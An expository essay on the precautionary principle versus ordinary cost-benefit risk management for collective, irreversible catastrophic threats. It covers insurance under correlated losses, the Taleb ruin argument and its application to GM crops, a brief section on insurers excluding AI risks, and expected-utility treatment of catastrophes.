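# The precautionary principle and ordinary risk management for collective catastrophic threats

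## Ordinary risk management and the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the idea that a serious threat to health, the environment or society can justify protective action before science has established the harm. It entered German environmental policy in the 1970s, spread through international declarations and treaties over the next two decades, and is now part of European Union law. The usual alternative is ordinary risk management, in which regulators, engineers and insurers estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, then ask whether preventing it is worth the cost. The two approaches lead to much the same decisions on most everyday hazards, but they differ on threats that would strike nearly everyone at once, cause losses far greater than the activity could ever earn, and leave irreparable damage.

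### The ordinary method

The economist Alan Randall (2011) gave the standard practice its name. In *Ordinary risk management*, he accepted both readings of the phrase, that the practice is the ordinary way of managing risks and that it works best for ordinary risks.

The work has two stages. In the first, risk assessment, scientists and engineers identify what could go wrong and estimate the chance and size of each harm. For air travel, they might estimate the number of accidents per million flights. They aim for objectivity, meaning that two analysts with the same data should arrive at similar figures. Values enter at the second stage, risk management, where officials compare the possible responses and choose one. Their main tool is cost-benefit analysis. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes it, analysts express every outcome, including deaths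 and lost habitats, in money by estimating what people would pay to avoid it or accept as compensation for it. They weight each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and favour the option with the largest expected net benefit.

Suppose a chemical depot stands beside a town. Engineers estimate that a serious leak has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and would cause $50 million in damage, so the expected loss is $500,000 a year. A containment wall would cost $200,000 a year and cut the chance to 1 in 500, reducing the expected loss to $100,000. The wall saves more than it costs, so the town builds it. A second wall at the same price would halve the remaining chance but save only another $50,000 a year, so the town does not build it and accepts a 1 in 500 chance of a leak each year.

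Whether the first wall is worth building depends heavily on the estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of a leak. If the wall removes four-fifths of the danger, however large the danger is, it pays for itself only when the true chance of a leak is above 1 in 200. The engineers can probably tell whether it is if they have decades of records from similar depots, but they may have no idea if nobody has stored the liquid before.

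### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists have separate words for these states of knowledge. Under *risk*, in the narrow sense, they know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. Under *uncertainty*, they know the outcomes but have no probabilities, or only vague and partial ones. Under *ignorance*, the list of outcomes is incomplete. The depot with decades of records is a case of risk. The depot with the new liquid is a case of uncertainty if a leak is the only thing that can go wrong, and of ignorance if the liquid can do damage that nobody has thought to look for.

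In *The Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Herman Cousy (1996) traces the terms "risk" and "uncertainty" to the economist Frank Knight's work in the 1920s. He concludes that people can calculate, and therefore insure, risks but not uncertainties. He borrows the economist Christian Gollier's formula that "precaution is to uncertainty, what prevention is to risk".

The formula is useful but a little too neat, because regulators seldom know nothing about probabilities. They usually have a rough sense that one outcome is more likely than another, which is less knowledge than the textbook definition of risk requires but more than the definition of uncertainty allows. The formula also obscures a disagreement about which dangers call for precaution. Cousy concludes that a merely remote accident does not, because its probability can still be known. Randall (2011), in *Threat and evidence*,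 looks instead for some combination of a non-trivial chance and extraordinarily great harm, which would seem to include some dangers whose probabilities are fairly well known.

Both sides can accept that analysts often assume more than they know. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this the tuxedo fallacy, after the casino, where the odds are known. An analyst commits it by writing "1 in 100" beside the new liquid just because the spreadsheet requires a number. The calculation then looks as reliable as the one for the old depot.

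### From *Vorsorge* to Wingspread

*Vorsorge* means foresight, or care taken in advance. Cousy finds the *Vorsorgeprinzip* among the basic principles of the West German government's first environmental programme, of 1971, at that time as a rather vague political maxim. The government's environmental report of 1976 gave it more content: policy should go beyond averting imminent dangers and repairing damage, and should protect the natural foundations of life. (The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* dates the principle's first appearance in German law to a clean-air act of 1970, and it lists a Swedish act of 1969 that let authorities restrict an activity on a mere risk, if the risk was not too remote.)

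German lawyers gradually developed a distinction between danger and suspicion of danger that is still important. There is *danger* when damage is probable, and the state must then avert it. When there is only a *suspicion* of danger, *Vorsorge* (precaution) applies. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, writes in *Precautionary principle* that plausible or serious indications of a risk are enough for the state to act in proportion to the concern, and that whoever is causing the concern must then refute them. The possible responses range from collecting information to a ban.

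Ministers included the idea in a declaration on the North Sea in 1987 and another at Bergen in 1990. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This demand is modest, because it rules out only one excuse for delay. A government could accept it in full and still do nothing because the available measures cost too much.

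Six years later, 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists met for three days at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, at the invitation of the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) and several partners. They thought that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove who had hurt them. Their statement, in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautions against any activity that threatens people's health or the environment, even if science has not fully established some cause-and-effect links. The proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". The statement also calls for an open and democratic process that examines the full range of alternatives, including not going ahead. It omits the earlier qualifiers "serious or irreversible"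 and "cost-effective".

In *Risk and Precaution*, Randall sorts the many published definitions of the precautionary principle into three groups by strength. The three differ widely when applied to a hypothetical solvent that some early studies link to kidney disease while others find no link.

- On the weak version, that of Bergen and Rio, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. The manufacturer may not argue that regulators should wait simply because the studies disagree, but it may argue that restrictions would cost too much.
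- On the middle version, uncertain harm justifies action. Randall's example is a definition that a UNESCO commission published in 2005, which covers harm that is plausible but unproven. Regulators now have a positive reason to do something about the solvent, though what they should do remains open.
- On the strong version, Wingspread's, uncertain harm requires action and the proponent bears the burden of proof. The manufacturer has to make the case for the solvent's safety, and the public does not have to make the case against it.

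Few people object to the weak version of the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act without decisive evidence. Even Cass Sunstein, who argues against the principle in general in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), finds this version quite sensible.

The argument is mostly about the strong version and how much proof of safety it requires, which the Wingspread statement does not specify. If a manufacturer has to prove that a product can never do harm, nothing new will reach the market. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that reading as a misconception and says the proponent must show safety up to some threshold, just as regulators once had to show harm up to some threshold. This second reading is more workable, but the conveners' own announcement encouraged the first by saying that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". A better argument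 for shifting the burden of proof is that a firm that must show safety before it sells has a reason to study its product, while a firm that may sell until somebody proves harm has a reason not to.

Randall uses asbestos to argue for acting early. People suspected it of harming health as early as 1906, and doctors reported cancers among asbestos workers in the 1930s and 1940s, but the European Union did not ban it completely until 1998–9. He reproduces a Dutch estimate that precautions in the 1960s, when the link to mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs) was likely but unproven, would have saved 34,000 lives in the Netherlands alone. The example is strong, but it was selected with the hindsight that the suspicion was right, so it shows how much harm a missed warning can do without showing how many similar suspicions prove unfounded.

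### Three features that strain the ordinary method

A threat is *collective* when its losses fall on all or most people together, so that no unaffected group can compensate the rest. It is *asymmetric* when the possible loss is far larger than the gain from running it, and *irreversible* when nobody could undo the harm at any feasible cost on a timescale that matters. People who write about catastrophe tend to run these together, but each can occur alone:

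- A power cut that darkens a whole country for an evening is collective. The loss per household is small, and the lights come back on.
- A householder who burns garden waste against a wooden shed, to save a trip to the tip, runs an asymmetric threat: he could lose the house to save half an hour. His insurer can still pay him out of other people's premiums, and he can rebuild.
- A landowner who clears a small patch of ancient forest for a valuable mine does something irreversible. The damage is local, though, and the mine may well be worth as much as the forest.

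Ordinary risk management can handle any one of these features, though not always well. It struggles when they combine, because each disables a different part of the method. When the depot's leak harms one town, the rest of the country can pay for the repairs, but a collective harm leaves no unaffected group to pay. Insurance depends on losses that fall on different people at different times, whereas a rise in sea level, Randall's example, would hit many coastal communities together.

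This calculation is harder to rely on when the possible harm is far larger than the cost of preventing it. If a leak would cause $50 billion in damage and nothing else changed, the wall would be worth building at any chance above 1 in 200,000. The decision would then depend on whether the true chance is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and no record of depots is long enough to settle that. If the harm is irreversible, the regulator also cannot correct a wrong estimate in the usual way, by learning from an accident and tightening the rules. In the extreme case the result is ruin, a loss from which the exposed system cannot recover, so no later gains can follow.

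### Evidence, threat and remedy

Most statements of the precautionary principle mention a harm, uncertainty and an action. Randall complains that they connect the three too loosely for a reader to tell how drastic the response should be, given the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the harm. In his general form of the principle, evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T calls for a remedy more potent than R.

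Randall defines a *threat* as a chance of harm, so T rises with the harm's size and likelihood. *Evidence* is the state of knowledge about that threat, and *remedy* covers any protective response, from preventing the harm to adapting after it occurs. The letters mark thresholds, which different principles set differently. Rio sets T at serious or irreversible damage and E somewhere short of full certainty. Wingspread lowers T to harm of any kind. Randall also lets the thresholds move together. If a remedy is likely to produce new evidence about the threat, he would invoke it for a smaller threat and on weaker evidence than he would otherwise require.

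The form leaves E, T and R open, so two people could both endorse it while disagreeing about every actual case. Randall narrows it by asking that a precautionary principle be neither foolish nor redundant. It would be foolish if it required people to avoid all risks, which is impossible, or if an unfounded panic could trigger it. It would be redundant if it recommended only what ordinary risk management already does. His fuller version therefore calls for measures beyond the ordinary ones only when there is credible scientific evidence of a plausible threat of disproportionate and, in most cases, asymmetric harm.

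Precaution supplements ordinary risk management rather than replacing it. In *Integrated risk management*, Randall (2011) proposes starting with a systematic assessment that sorts cases into benign ones, manageable risks and disproportionate threats. Ordinary risk management still handles the manageable risks, while disproportionate threats get stronger remedies. Even for these threats, he follows economists in holding that officials should achieve a given level of protection at the lowest feasible cost and compare the dangers of acting with those of not acting, since a measure against one hazard can create another.

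Randall's position faces two opposing objections. The Wingspread group held that decisions based on risk assessment had failed and that people needed new principles for conducting their affairs, which sounds like more than an additional tool. Some economists and philosophers argue that the ordinary method already contains all the precaution anyone needs, because a sufficiently terrible outcome will dominate the calculation even at a small probability. This argument is persuasive when the probabilities are known but much less so when they are not, which is when Randall's supplement is most needed. I think his scheme is fairly clearly weakest at the sorting stage, because somebody has to decide which threats are disproportionate using the kind of assessment that is least reliable for those threats.

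### Three kinds of remedy

Randall argues in *Remedy* (2011) that precautionary remedies differ from ordinary ones mainly in timing and degree. He considers it a caricature to describe the precautionary principle as a way of banning things, as critics often do. Three precautionary remedies matter most for collective catastrophic threats. *Prohibition* forbids everyone from carrying out the activity. *Mitigation* reduces the likelihood or size of the harm while the activity continues. To *pause, study and reassess* is to halt the activity temporarily while doing research, then decide whether to resume, restrict or ban it.

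Which approach suits a given threat depends largely on whether the harm can be undone and how much can be learned by waiting, but also on when the question comes up. While a new substance or technology is still in the laboratory, researchers can often test it in confinement before anyone decides whether to release it. Randall expects precaution to be cheapest and most effective at that point. There is no such point for a system already under stress from everyday use, but a temporary halt can still work. For example, a government can suspend fishing until the stock recovers. The hardest cases are new substances or technologies that have already spread. Manufacturers made roughly 1.5 million tons of PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, before production was banned in the 1970s, four decades after the first evidence that they were toxic. By the time Randall wrote, the United States had spent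 more than $50 billion cleaning up the contaminated sites, and the work was far from complete.

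## Why insurance fails when everyone is exposed at once

An insurer can pay to rebuild one family's burnt house because thousands of families whose houses didn't burn also pay premiums. Suppose 10,000 households each have a 1% chance of losing $100,000 this year. The expected loss is $1,000 per household, but each will lose either nothing or $100,000. A household would need $100,000 in savings to be sure of covering the loss without insurance.

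The households do much better by pooling their risks if their losses are independent, meaning that one household's loss doesn't make another's more likely. About 100 of them will suffer a loss each year, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so the total comes to about $10 million, give or take $1 million. An insurer with $13 million can pay every claim in all but one or two years in a thousand, and that is only $1,300 per household. The law of large numbers explains the saving, because the average loss settles towards its expected value as a pool of independent risks grows. The typical variation is as large as the expected loss with 100 households, a tenth of it with 10,000, and a hundredth with a million.

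If all 10,000 households instead live below the same dam, which has a 1% chance of bursting each year, each household still has a 1% chance of losing $100,000, and the expected total is still $10 million. But in 99 years out of 100 nobody claims, and in the other year everybody does, for a total of $1 billion. The $13 million would cover only 1.3 cents of each dollar claimed. To be sure of paying in full, the insurer needs $100,000 for every household, which is as much as each household would have had to set aside without insurance. The insurer could try to save up the premiums over a century, but the dam has a nearly 10% chance of bursting in the first ten years.

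Randall calls the first kind of risk idiosyncratic and the second systemic. Cautious people will pay more than their expected loss to get rid of an idiosyncratic risk, and an insurer can accept it with little need for caution of its own. He also describes some economists' argument that a national treasury is large enough to insure itself, so the state should reduce a hazard only until further reductions cost more than the losses they prevent. That seems reasonable for one dam in a large country, but much less so when the loss is a large share of everything the country owns, because the treasury's income then falls along with everyone else's.

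### How little correlation it takes

Most real risks lie between the scattered households and the dam. *The Unholy Trinity* (Kousky and Cooke, 2009) calculates what an insurer must charge if it sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of loss, and wants no more than a 0.5% chance of insolvency. The price depends on the correlation between policies, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always lose together. The insurer must charge 1.26 times the expected loss if losses are independent, 1.85 times if every pair of policies has a correlation of 0.001, and 3.58 times if the correlation is 0.01.

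The effect is so large because a pool of 10,000 policies contains nearly 50 million pairs. For *n* policies with a chance of loss *p* and a correlation *ρ*, the variance of the number of losses is

*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

When *ρ* is 0.001, the bracket is about 11 and the standard deviation is more than three times as large as in the independent case. When *ρ* is 0.01, the bracket is about 101 and the standard deviation is ten times as large. Selling more policies no longer helps much, because at a correlation of 0.01 the standard deviation stays about as large as the expected loss however big the pool gets.

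Kousky and Cooke then asked who would buy at these prices. They assumed that an extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are, and that a homeowner insures the whole house or none of it. At a premium of 1.26 times the expected loss, insurance is worth buying for anyone whose house makes up between 37.5% and 98.8% of their wealth. Richer people would rather bear the risk, and poorer people cannot afford the premium. At 1.85 times, the range shrinks to between 75.5% and 98.2%. At 3.58 times, nobody should buy, so the market can disappear even when buyers and sellers both behave sensibly. Real homeowners can insure part of a house, which softens the result, but higher premiums would still tend to reduce demand.

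Kousky and Cooke compared flood claims in randomly chosen pairs of American counties and found an average correlation of 0.04, with 91% of the individual correlations statistically indistinguishable from zero. An insurer might not notice correlations this small. Between one group of 500 counties and another, however, the average correlation was 0.71.

### When one year outweighs the rest

Besides being correlated, losses from natural disasters often have a *fat-tailed* distribution, in which extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average or the total. Human weights, by contrast, have a *thin-tailed* distribution. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so no one person can noticeably change the total weight of a crowd. Kousky and Cooke use a working definition of fat tails in which the chance of a loss greater than *x* is *kx*<sup>−*α*</sup> once *x* is large enough. The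 smaller *α* is, the fatter the tail. If *α* is 1, a loss twice as large is half as likely. When *α* is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and pooling does not thin the tail even if the losses are independent. When *α* is 1 or less, the expected loss is also infinite. Economists face the same difficulty in estimating climate damage.

An insurer with a fat-tailed risk cannot learn much from a run of quiet years. *Are Catastrophes Insurable*, a shorter account of the same research in Resources, uses the US government's flood insurance programme as its main example. The programme's claims averaged $553 million a year before 2004. Adding 2004 and 2005, the year of Hurricane Katrina, raised the average to $1.18 billion. Similarly, property insurers in Florida had a return on net worth of 25% for 1993 to 2003, but −38.1% once the next two hurricane seasons were included.

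After Katrina, claims also rose together on homes, cargo, cars, floating casinos, workers' compensation and life insurance, which normally have little to do with each other. Investors can take over some of this risk by buying catastrophe bonds, on which they lose their money if a specified disaster happens. One such bond missed an interest payment when the bank Lehman Brothers failed, even though the bonds' supposed attraction was that hurricanes have nothing to do with the stock market.

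An insurer that keeps its chance of insolvency at 0.5% has no particular reason to care how large its losses are in the worst 0.5% of years, which is when almost all collective catastrophes would occur. If the insurer fails, state guarantee funds pay its customers, so Kousky and Cooke conclude that the most extreme losses in effect pass to the public.

### How insurers treat such threats

Governments have often stepped in when private insurers would not provide enough cover. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the nuclear industry's liability for an accident, because insurers would cover only a fraction of the possible damage. The cap shifts losses above it to some mixture of victims and taxpayers, without reducing the damage itself. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers withdrew cover for terrorism, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance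 Act, under which the federal government shares the losses from a very large attack.

Insurers under that programme must also estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of these exercises, in which a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The insurers can estimate their losses because they know which buildings they cover there and the assumed wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues think that the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is harder to insure because nobody can yet list the events that insurers might need to price. They propose that one group should keep inventing detailed catastrophe scenarios while a separate group of underwriters estimates their likelihood and cost.

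Many insurers have prepared to exclude AI losses. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute AI exclusion" for policies that cover directors and professional errors (Carrier Management, 2026). Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. By the middle of the year insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Seven insurers made more than 60% of the filings covered in Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

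The number of filings overstates the evidence for a retreat, because a filing lets an insurer use an exclusion without obliging it to, and few exclusions had reached actual policies. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if they imposed the exclusions. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, cites an estimate by the broker Aon that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers cover is "silent", meaning that ordinary policies neither explicitly include nor exclude it. Most lawsuits so far concern copyright, privacy, discrimination and similar matters, which an insurer could reasonably avoid just because it has so few past claims to go on.

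Some insurance specialists do give correlation as the reason. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports the view of Aon's Kevin Kalinich that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but could not price a fault in one widely used model that set off thousands of claims at once. According to a study by the economist Martin Eling, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, errors with clear causes and limited losses look insurable, while failures that hit many organisations together are much harder to cover.

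Insurers offer little cover compared with the possible claims. The reinsurer Munich Re sells cover for model errors of up to $50 million. Semafor reported that OpenAI might have as much as $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though its sources disagreed about the figure. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the AI developer Anthropic warning investors before its planned share sale that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in these filings, so the warning is not a forecast, but it is consistent with what insurers say.

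### What a payment cannot repair

Even an insurer with unlimited money could not restore what everyone lost, because money is useful only if it can buy labor, food and medicine. Construction costs rose after Hurricane Katrina as so many owners tried to rebuild at once. If a disaster destroys most of a country's buildings and kills many of its builders, paying every claim in full mainly drives up prices.

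Money cannot replace some losses. Life insurance pays the survivors but does nothing for the person who died. After a species goes extinct, a fund could pay to search for other species, but not to bring that one back. If everybody dies, nobody is left to file or pay a claim. Insurance depends on most of the world carrying on as before, and the worst collective threats put that in doubt.

### The ruin argument

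Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read, Raphael Douady and colleagues built a version of the precautionary principle around this problem in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). Taleb is a former options trader known for his books on extreme events, and Read is a philosopher. They start from the idea of ruin. A gambler who loses all his money, unlike one who loses half, can't keep betting to win it back.

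The first question is whether harm would stay *local* or become *systemic*, meaning it could spread through the whole system. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic and steps in front of a car doesn't make anyone else do the same, but an infectious disease or a banking panic can spread from one place to the next. The second question is whether the possible losses have thin or fat tails. The two are related because independent local shocks tend to cancel out, while connected ones can reinforce each other. In the years before the 2008 financial crash, for instance, banks became more dependent on each other while the statistics looked unusually stable.

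The two questions give four quadrants:

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tails** | I. Safe | II. Safe, with calculated risks |
| **Fat tails** | III. Safe, with rigorous risk management | IV. The precautionary principle applies |

Taleb and colleagues leave the first three quadrants to ordinary methods. In the fourth, they would forbid an action unless its proponents can show with near-certainty that it is safe, whether the probability of ruin is large or small, known or unknown. This rule requires stronger proof than most versions of the precautionary principle but covers far fewer cases, because it is decisive only where the harm could be both systemic and irreversible.

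Scientific doubt about a global danger should make people more careful, not less, when ruin is possible. If a model of the danger is unreliable, the true danger may be smaller or larger than the model predicts. A smaller danger can do no better than leave people alive, while a larger one could kill them.

### Does repetition make ruin certain?

Taleb and colleagues' main mathematical argument is that small risks of ruin, taken often enough, make ruin almost certain. Someone who accepts one such risk because it is small will presumably accept the next for the same reason. If each exposure carries an independent chance *p* of ruin, the chance of ruin after *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of ruin is about 1% after 100 exposures, 50% after 6,931 and 63% after 10,000.

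A government should therefore judge the rule it is following as well as the single case in front of it. A regulator who approves every gamble with a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin runs a much larger risk overall than any single gamble carries. In their essay *Risky Business*, Read and David Burnham make the stronger claim that ruin is "a statistical certainty" if people continue the ruinous action, just as someone who keeps jumping off a two-storey building will eventually die.

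That follows only if the risk per jump doesn't fall too quickly. Suppose the first exposure carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, the second 1 in 20,000, the third 1 in 40,000, and so on, halving each time. The risks add up to 2 in 10,000, and the chance of ruin never exceeds that sum, even over endless exposures. In general, there is a positive chance of surviving an endless series of independent risks when their sum is finite and no single one is certain to be fatal. But if the risks fall more slowly, as in 1 in 10,000, 1 in 20,000, 1 in 30,000, and so on, their sum grows without limit and ruin is eventually certain.

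| Risk per exposure | Ruin within 100 exposures | Ruin within 10,000 exposures | Ruin ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | Certain |
| 1 in 10,000, 1 in 20,000, 1 in 30,000 … | 0.05% | 0.1% | Certain |
| Halving from 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Ruin that is eventually "certain" can still be extremely remote. In the middle row, the number of exposures needed to bring the chance of ruin to 50% has about 3,000 digits.

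So the arithmetic by itself supports either stopping a dangerous activity or quickly making it safer. Whether the risk can fall fast enough depends on what people can learn while the activity continues. They can't learn from ruin as airlines learn from crashes, so the risk can fall only if they can learn from near misses, small failures or contained experiments.

The argument also becomes less clear when refusing the activity is dangerous too. Suppose a society faces a 3 in 10,000 chance of ruin each year from natural pandemics, and a new technology would cut that to 1 in 10,000 but add a 1 in 10,000 risk of its own. Over a thousand years, the chance of ruin is about 26% without the technology and 18% with it, so someone who cared only about avoiding ruin should accept it. Taleb and colleagues would distrust this example because they think adding a new intervention to a complex system is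 "almost guaranteed" to have unforeseen consequences. They would rather remove the cause of a threat. They may often be right, but their claim about how likely interventions are to go wrong needs evidence from actual interventions.

### Infinite cost

Their second argument does not depend on repetition. They measure harm as the amount of destruction multiplied by how long it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite. Any nonzero chance of ruin then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh, so cost-benefit analysis stops being useful.

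Treating ruin as infinitely bad makes it impossible to compare two dangerous options. A policy with a one in a million chance of ending humanity has infinite expected harm, and so does a policy with a one in two chance. Almost anyone would prefer the first, but by this calculation they are equally bad. If every option, including doing nothing, carries some chance of ruin, the principle offers no basis for choosing between them. Assigning ruin an enormous but finite harm avoids this problem, because the second policy is then 500,000 times worse than the first. Choosing the option with the lowest chance of ruin also avoids it, but someone then has to estimate the chances.

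Readers raised related objections when the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the paper on his blog. One suggested that a technology's benefits, as well as its costs, might be infinite. Another pointed out that Taleb and colleagues treat a human life as bounded in duration. If every life has a finite value and the universe will contain a finite number of lives, extinction destroys a vast but finite amount. Someone compared the argument to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of infinite reward overrides everything else. Gelman was generally sympathetic and thought it reasonable to treat highly correlated risks, such as asteroid impacts and global wars, differently from car crashes. But he was wary of appeals to "the burden of proof" because people who make them tend to count only one side of a bet.

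Taleb and colleagues do have a way to stop the principle from forbidding everything. They treat some risks as having practically zero probability, on the ground that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. This is why scratching one's nose does not count as a threat to the planet. It is a sensible exemption, but it is a judgement about probability. (The record is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be around to examine it on a planet that had not survived.)

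### Judging "systemic" without probabilities

Much therefore depends on the first of Taleb and colleagues' two questions. They say scientists can tell whether a risk is systemic by studying how the parts of a system connect, without knowing exactly what would go wrong or how likely it is. They illustrate this with two technologies that many environmentalists oppose, and reach a different verdict on each.

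"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" does not apply the principle to small-scale nuclear power. An accident can do great damage, but researchers have studied the hazards thoroughly, and the harm would be far from global. Governments can use careful cost-benefit analysis, which should also count the harm from whatever replaces a closed reactor. The principle would apply above some larger scale, which the paper proposes to determine "by direct analysis". That sounds very much like an ordinary risk assessment. If so, officials need ordinary risk assessment to decide when the precautionary principle should replace it.

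Taleb and colleagues place genetically modified (GM) crops in the fourth quadrant. The plants can breed with wild relatives, after which nobody can separate the two. Almost everyone eats them, and by 2014 they made up nearly 90% of the corn and 94% of the soybeans grown in the United States. Traditional breeders change plants slowly and in many places, so a harmful variety tends to die out where it appears. Genetic engineers can put a new combination of genes into huge fields of a single crop within a few years. Taleb and colleagues conclude that governments should severely limit GM crops.

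These facts show that a modified gene could travel a long way, but it takes biological evidence to show that it would do catastrophic harm when it arrived. Vaccines illustrate the difficulty. The paper exempts them because they lack systemic risk, yet doctors give some vaccines to most of the world's children, an exposure at least as wide as that of corn syrup. The best reason for treating the two differently is still a reason about probability, namely that hidden, delayed, universal harm from a tested vaccine seems very unlikely.

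Several of Gelman's readers complained that the paper never clearly defines "systemic" or gives a method for settling disputes about it. Taleb and colleagues had dismissed demands for biological expertise as the "carpenter fallacy", arguing that nobody asks a carpenter about the odds at roulette. One reader replied that a carpenter is useful for checking whether the wheel is fair. Others defended the paper, and one said its point is that people cannot list everything a new organism might do to an ecosystem, such as starting a chain of events that kills off the bees over a decade. A critic answered that a GM crop might equally save the bees from an extinction already coming.

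The evidence on ordinary harms and benefits has mostly favoured GM crops. A review by Klümper and Qaim found that they had on average cut pesticide use by 37%, raised yields by 22% and raised farmers' profits by 68%. Taleb and colleagues argued, however, that pesticide use was rising again as weeds became resistant, and that people might be eating more pesticide in crops that produce their own. This dispute has little to do with the risk of ruin. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on the market were riskier to human health than conventional ones. They also found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, though they considered resistant weeds and insects a serious problem for farmers.

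Taleb and colleagues would not accept this as proof of safety. They point out that surviving several rounds of Russian roulette does not make the game safe, and they are right about the statistics. By 2016, farmers had grown GM crops commercially for about 20 years. From that record alone, 20 seasons without a catastrophe, one could be 95% confident only that the chance per season was below about 14%, a limit far above 1 in 10,000. Stronger reassurance has to come from what biologists know about genes, proteins and plants, including how much of what happens in genetic modification also happens in conventional breeding. The dispute is therefore about how far to trust that knowledge, and someone who rules it out in advance has no way to tell a dangerous crop from a harmless one.

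The possible harm from precaution is easier to see. Golden rice is a GM variety that contains a precursor of vitamin A, intended for poor people who lack the vitamin. Taleb and colleagues prefer alternatives such as adding vitamins to food, and they compare the argument that GM crops are needed to prevent famine to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. Waiting does little harm if the alternatives reach everyone, but if they don't, the precaution harms the people who go without. If the possible harm from GM crops is treated as infinite, those people's loss can never affect the decision.

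The Supreme Court of the Philippines ruled against genetically modified crops, and Read and Burnham welcomed the ruling as the first to rest decisively on the precautionary principle. The court set it aside in 2016 because the case had become moot, without deciding whether the crops were dangerous.

Tracing connections is still useful, even if it cannot justify a ban by itself, because it shows where a barrier could keep harm local. Taleb and colleagues recommend such barriers, and Kousky and Cooke reach a similar conclusion from the insurer's perspective. The 1906 San Francisco earthquake broke the gas mains, which started fires, and the water mains, so nobody could put the fires out. Engineers can now lay gas and water pipes that survive the shaking, so a city with them can have a serious earthquake without also burning down.

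## Cost-benefit analysis of catastrophes

Taleb and colleagues reject cost-benefit analysis wherever ruin is possible. Many economists object that cost-benefit analysis already gives heavy weight to terrible outcomes.

In *Catastrophe* (2004), the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued at length for applying cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes. He used it to support aggressive controls on greenhouse gases (Sunstein 2005, *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*), although critics often see the method as an excuse for doing nothing. His minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction was $600 trillion (Phillips-Robins 2022, *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*). That is about $100,000 for each person then alive, far less than the $6.1 million at which the US Environmental Protection Agency valued a life at the time. A 1 in 10 million chance of extinction each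 year has an expected cost of $60 million a year at Posner's valuation and about $3.7 billion a year at the agency's.

### How risk aversion enters the calculation

These sums treat a loss of $10 billion as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of $1 billion. Economists usually reject that for very large losses, because people who have lost nearly everything miss the next dollar more than rich people do. They therefore work with *expected utility*, which weights each outcome by its probability and by how much good the money does. A common formula for utility is

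*u*(*C*) = *C*<sup>1−*η*</sup> / (1 − *η*),

where *C* is consumption and *η* (eta) measures risk aversion. When *η* is 1, the logarithm of *C* takes the formula's place. When *η* is 2, an extra dollar does four times as much good for someone with half the income.

Suppose the world produces and consumes $100 trillion a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 90% of next year's output. The expected loss is $90 billion. If *η* is 2 and normal consumption is counted as 1, utility is −1 in a normal year and −10 in the disastrous one, so expected utility is −(0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10), or −1.009. People would get the same utility from a guaranteed consumption of 1/1.009, or about 0.991. They should therefore be willing to give up 0.89% of output, or $890 billion, to eliminate the risk. Ordinary expected-utility analysis, without a precautionary principle, thus justifies giving up nearly ten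 times the expected loss.

| Risk aversion (*η*) | Worth paying to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 90% | The same for losing 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | $90 billion | $99 billion |
| 1 | $230 billion | $460 billion |
| 2 | $890 billion | $9 trillion |
| 3 | $4.6 trillion | $70 trillion |

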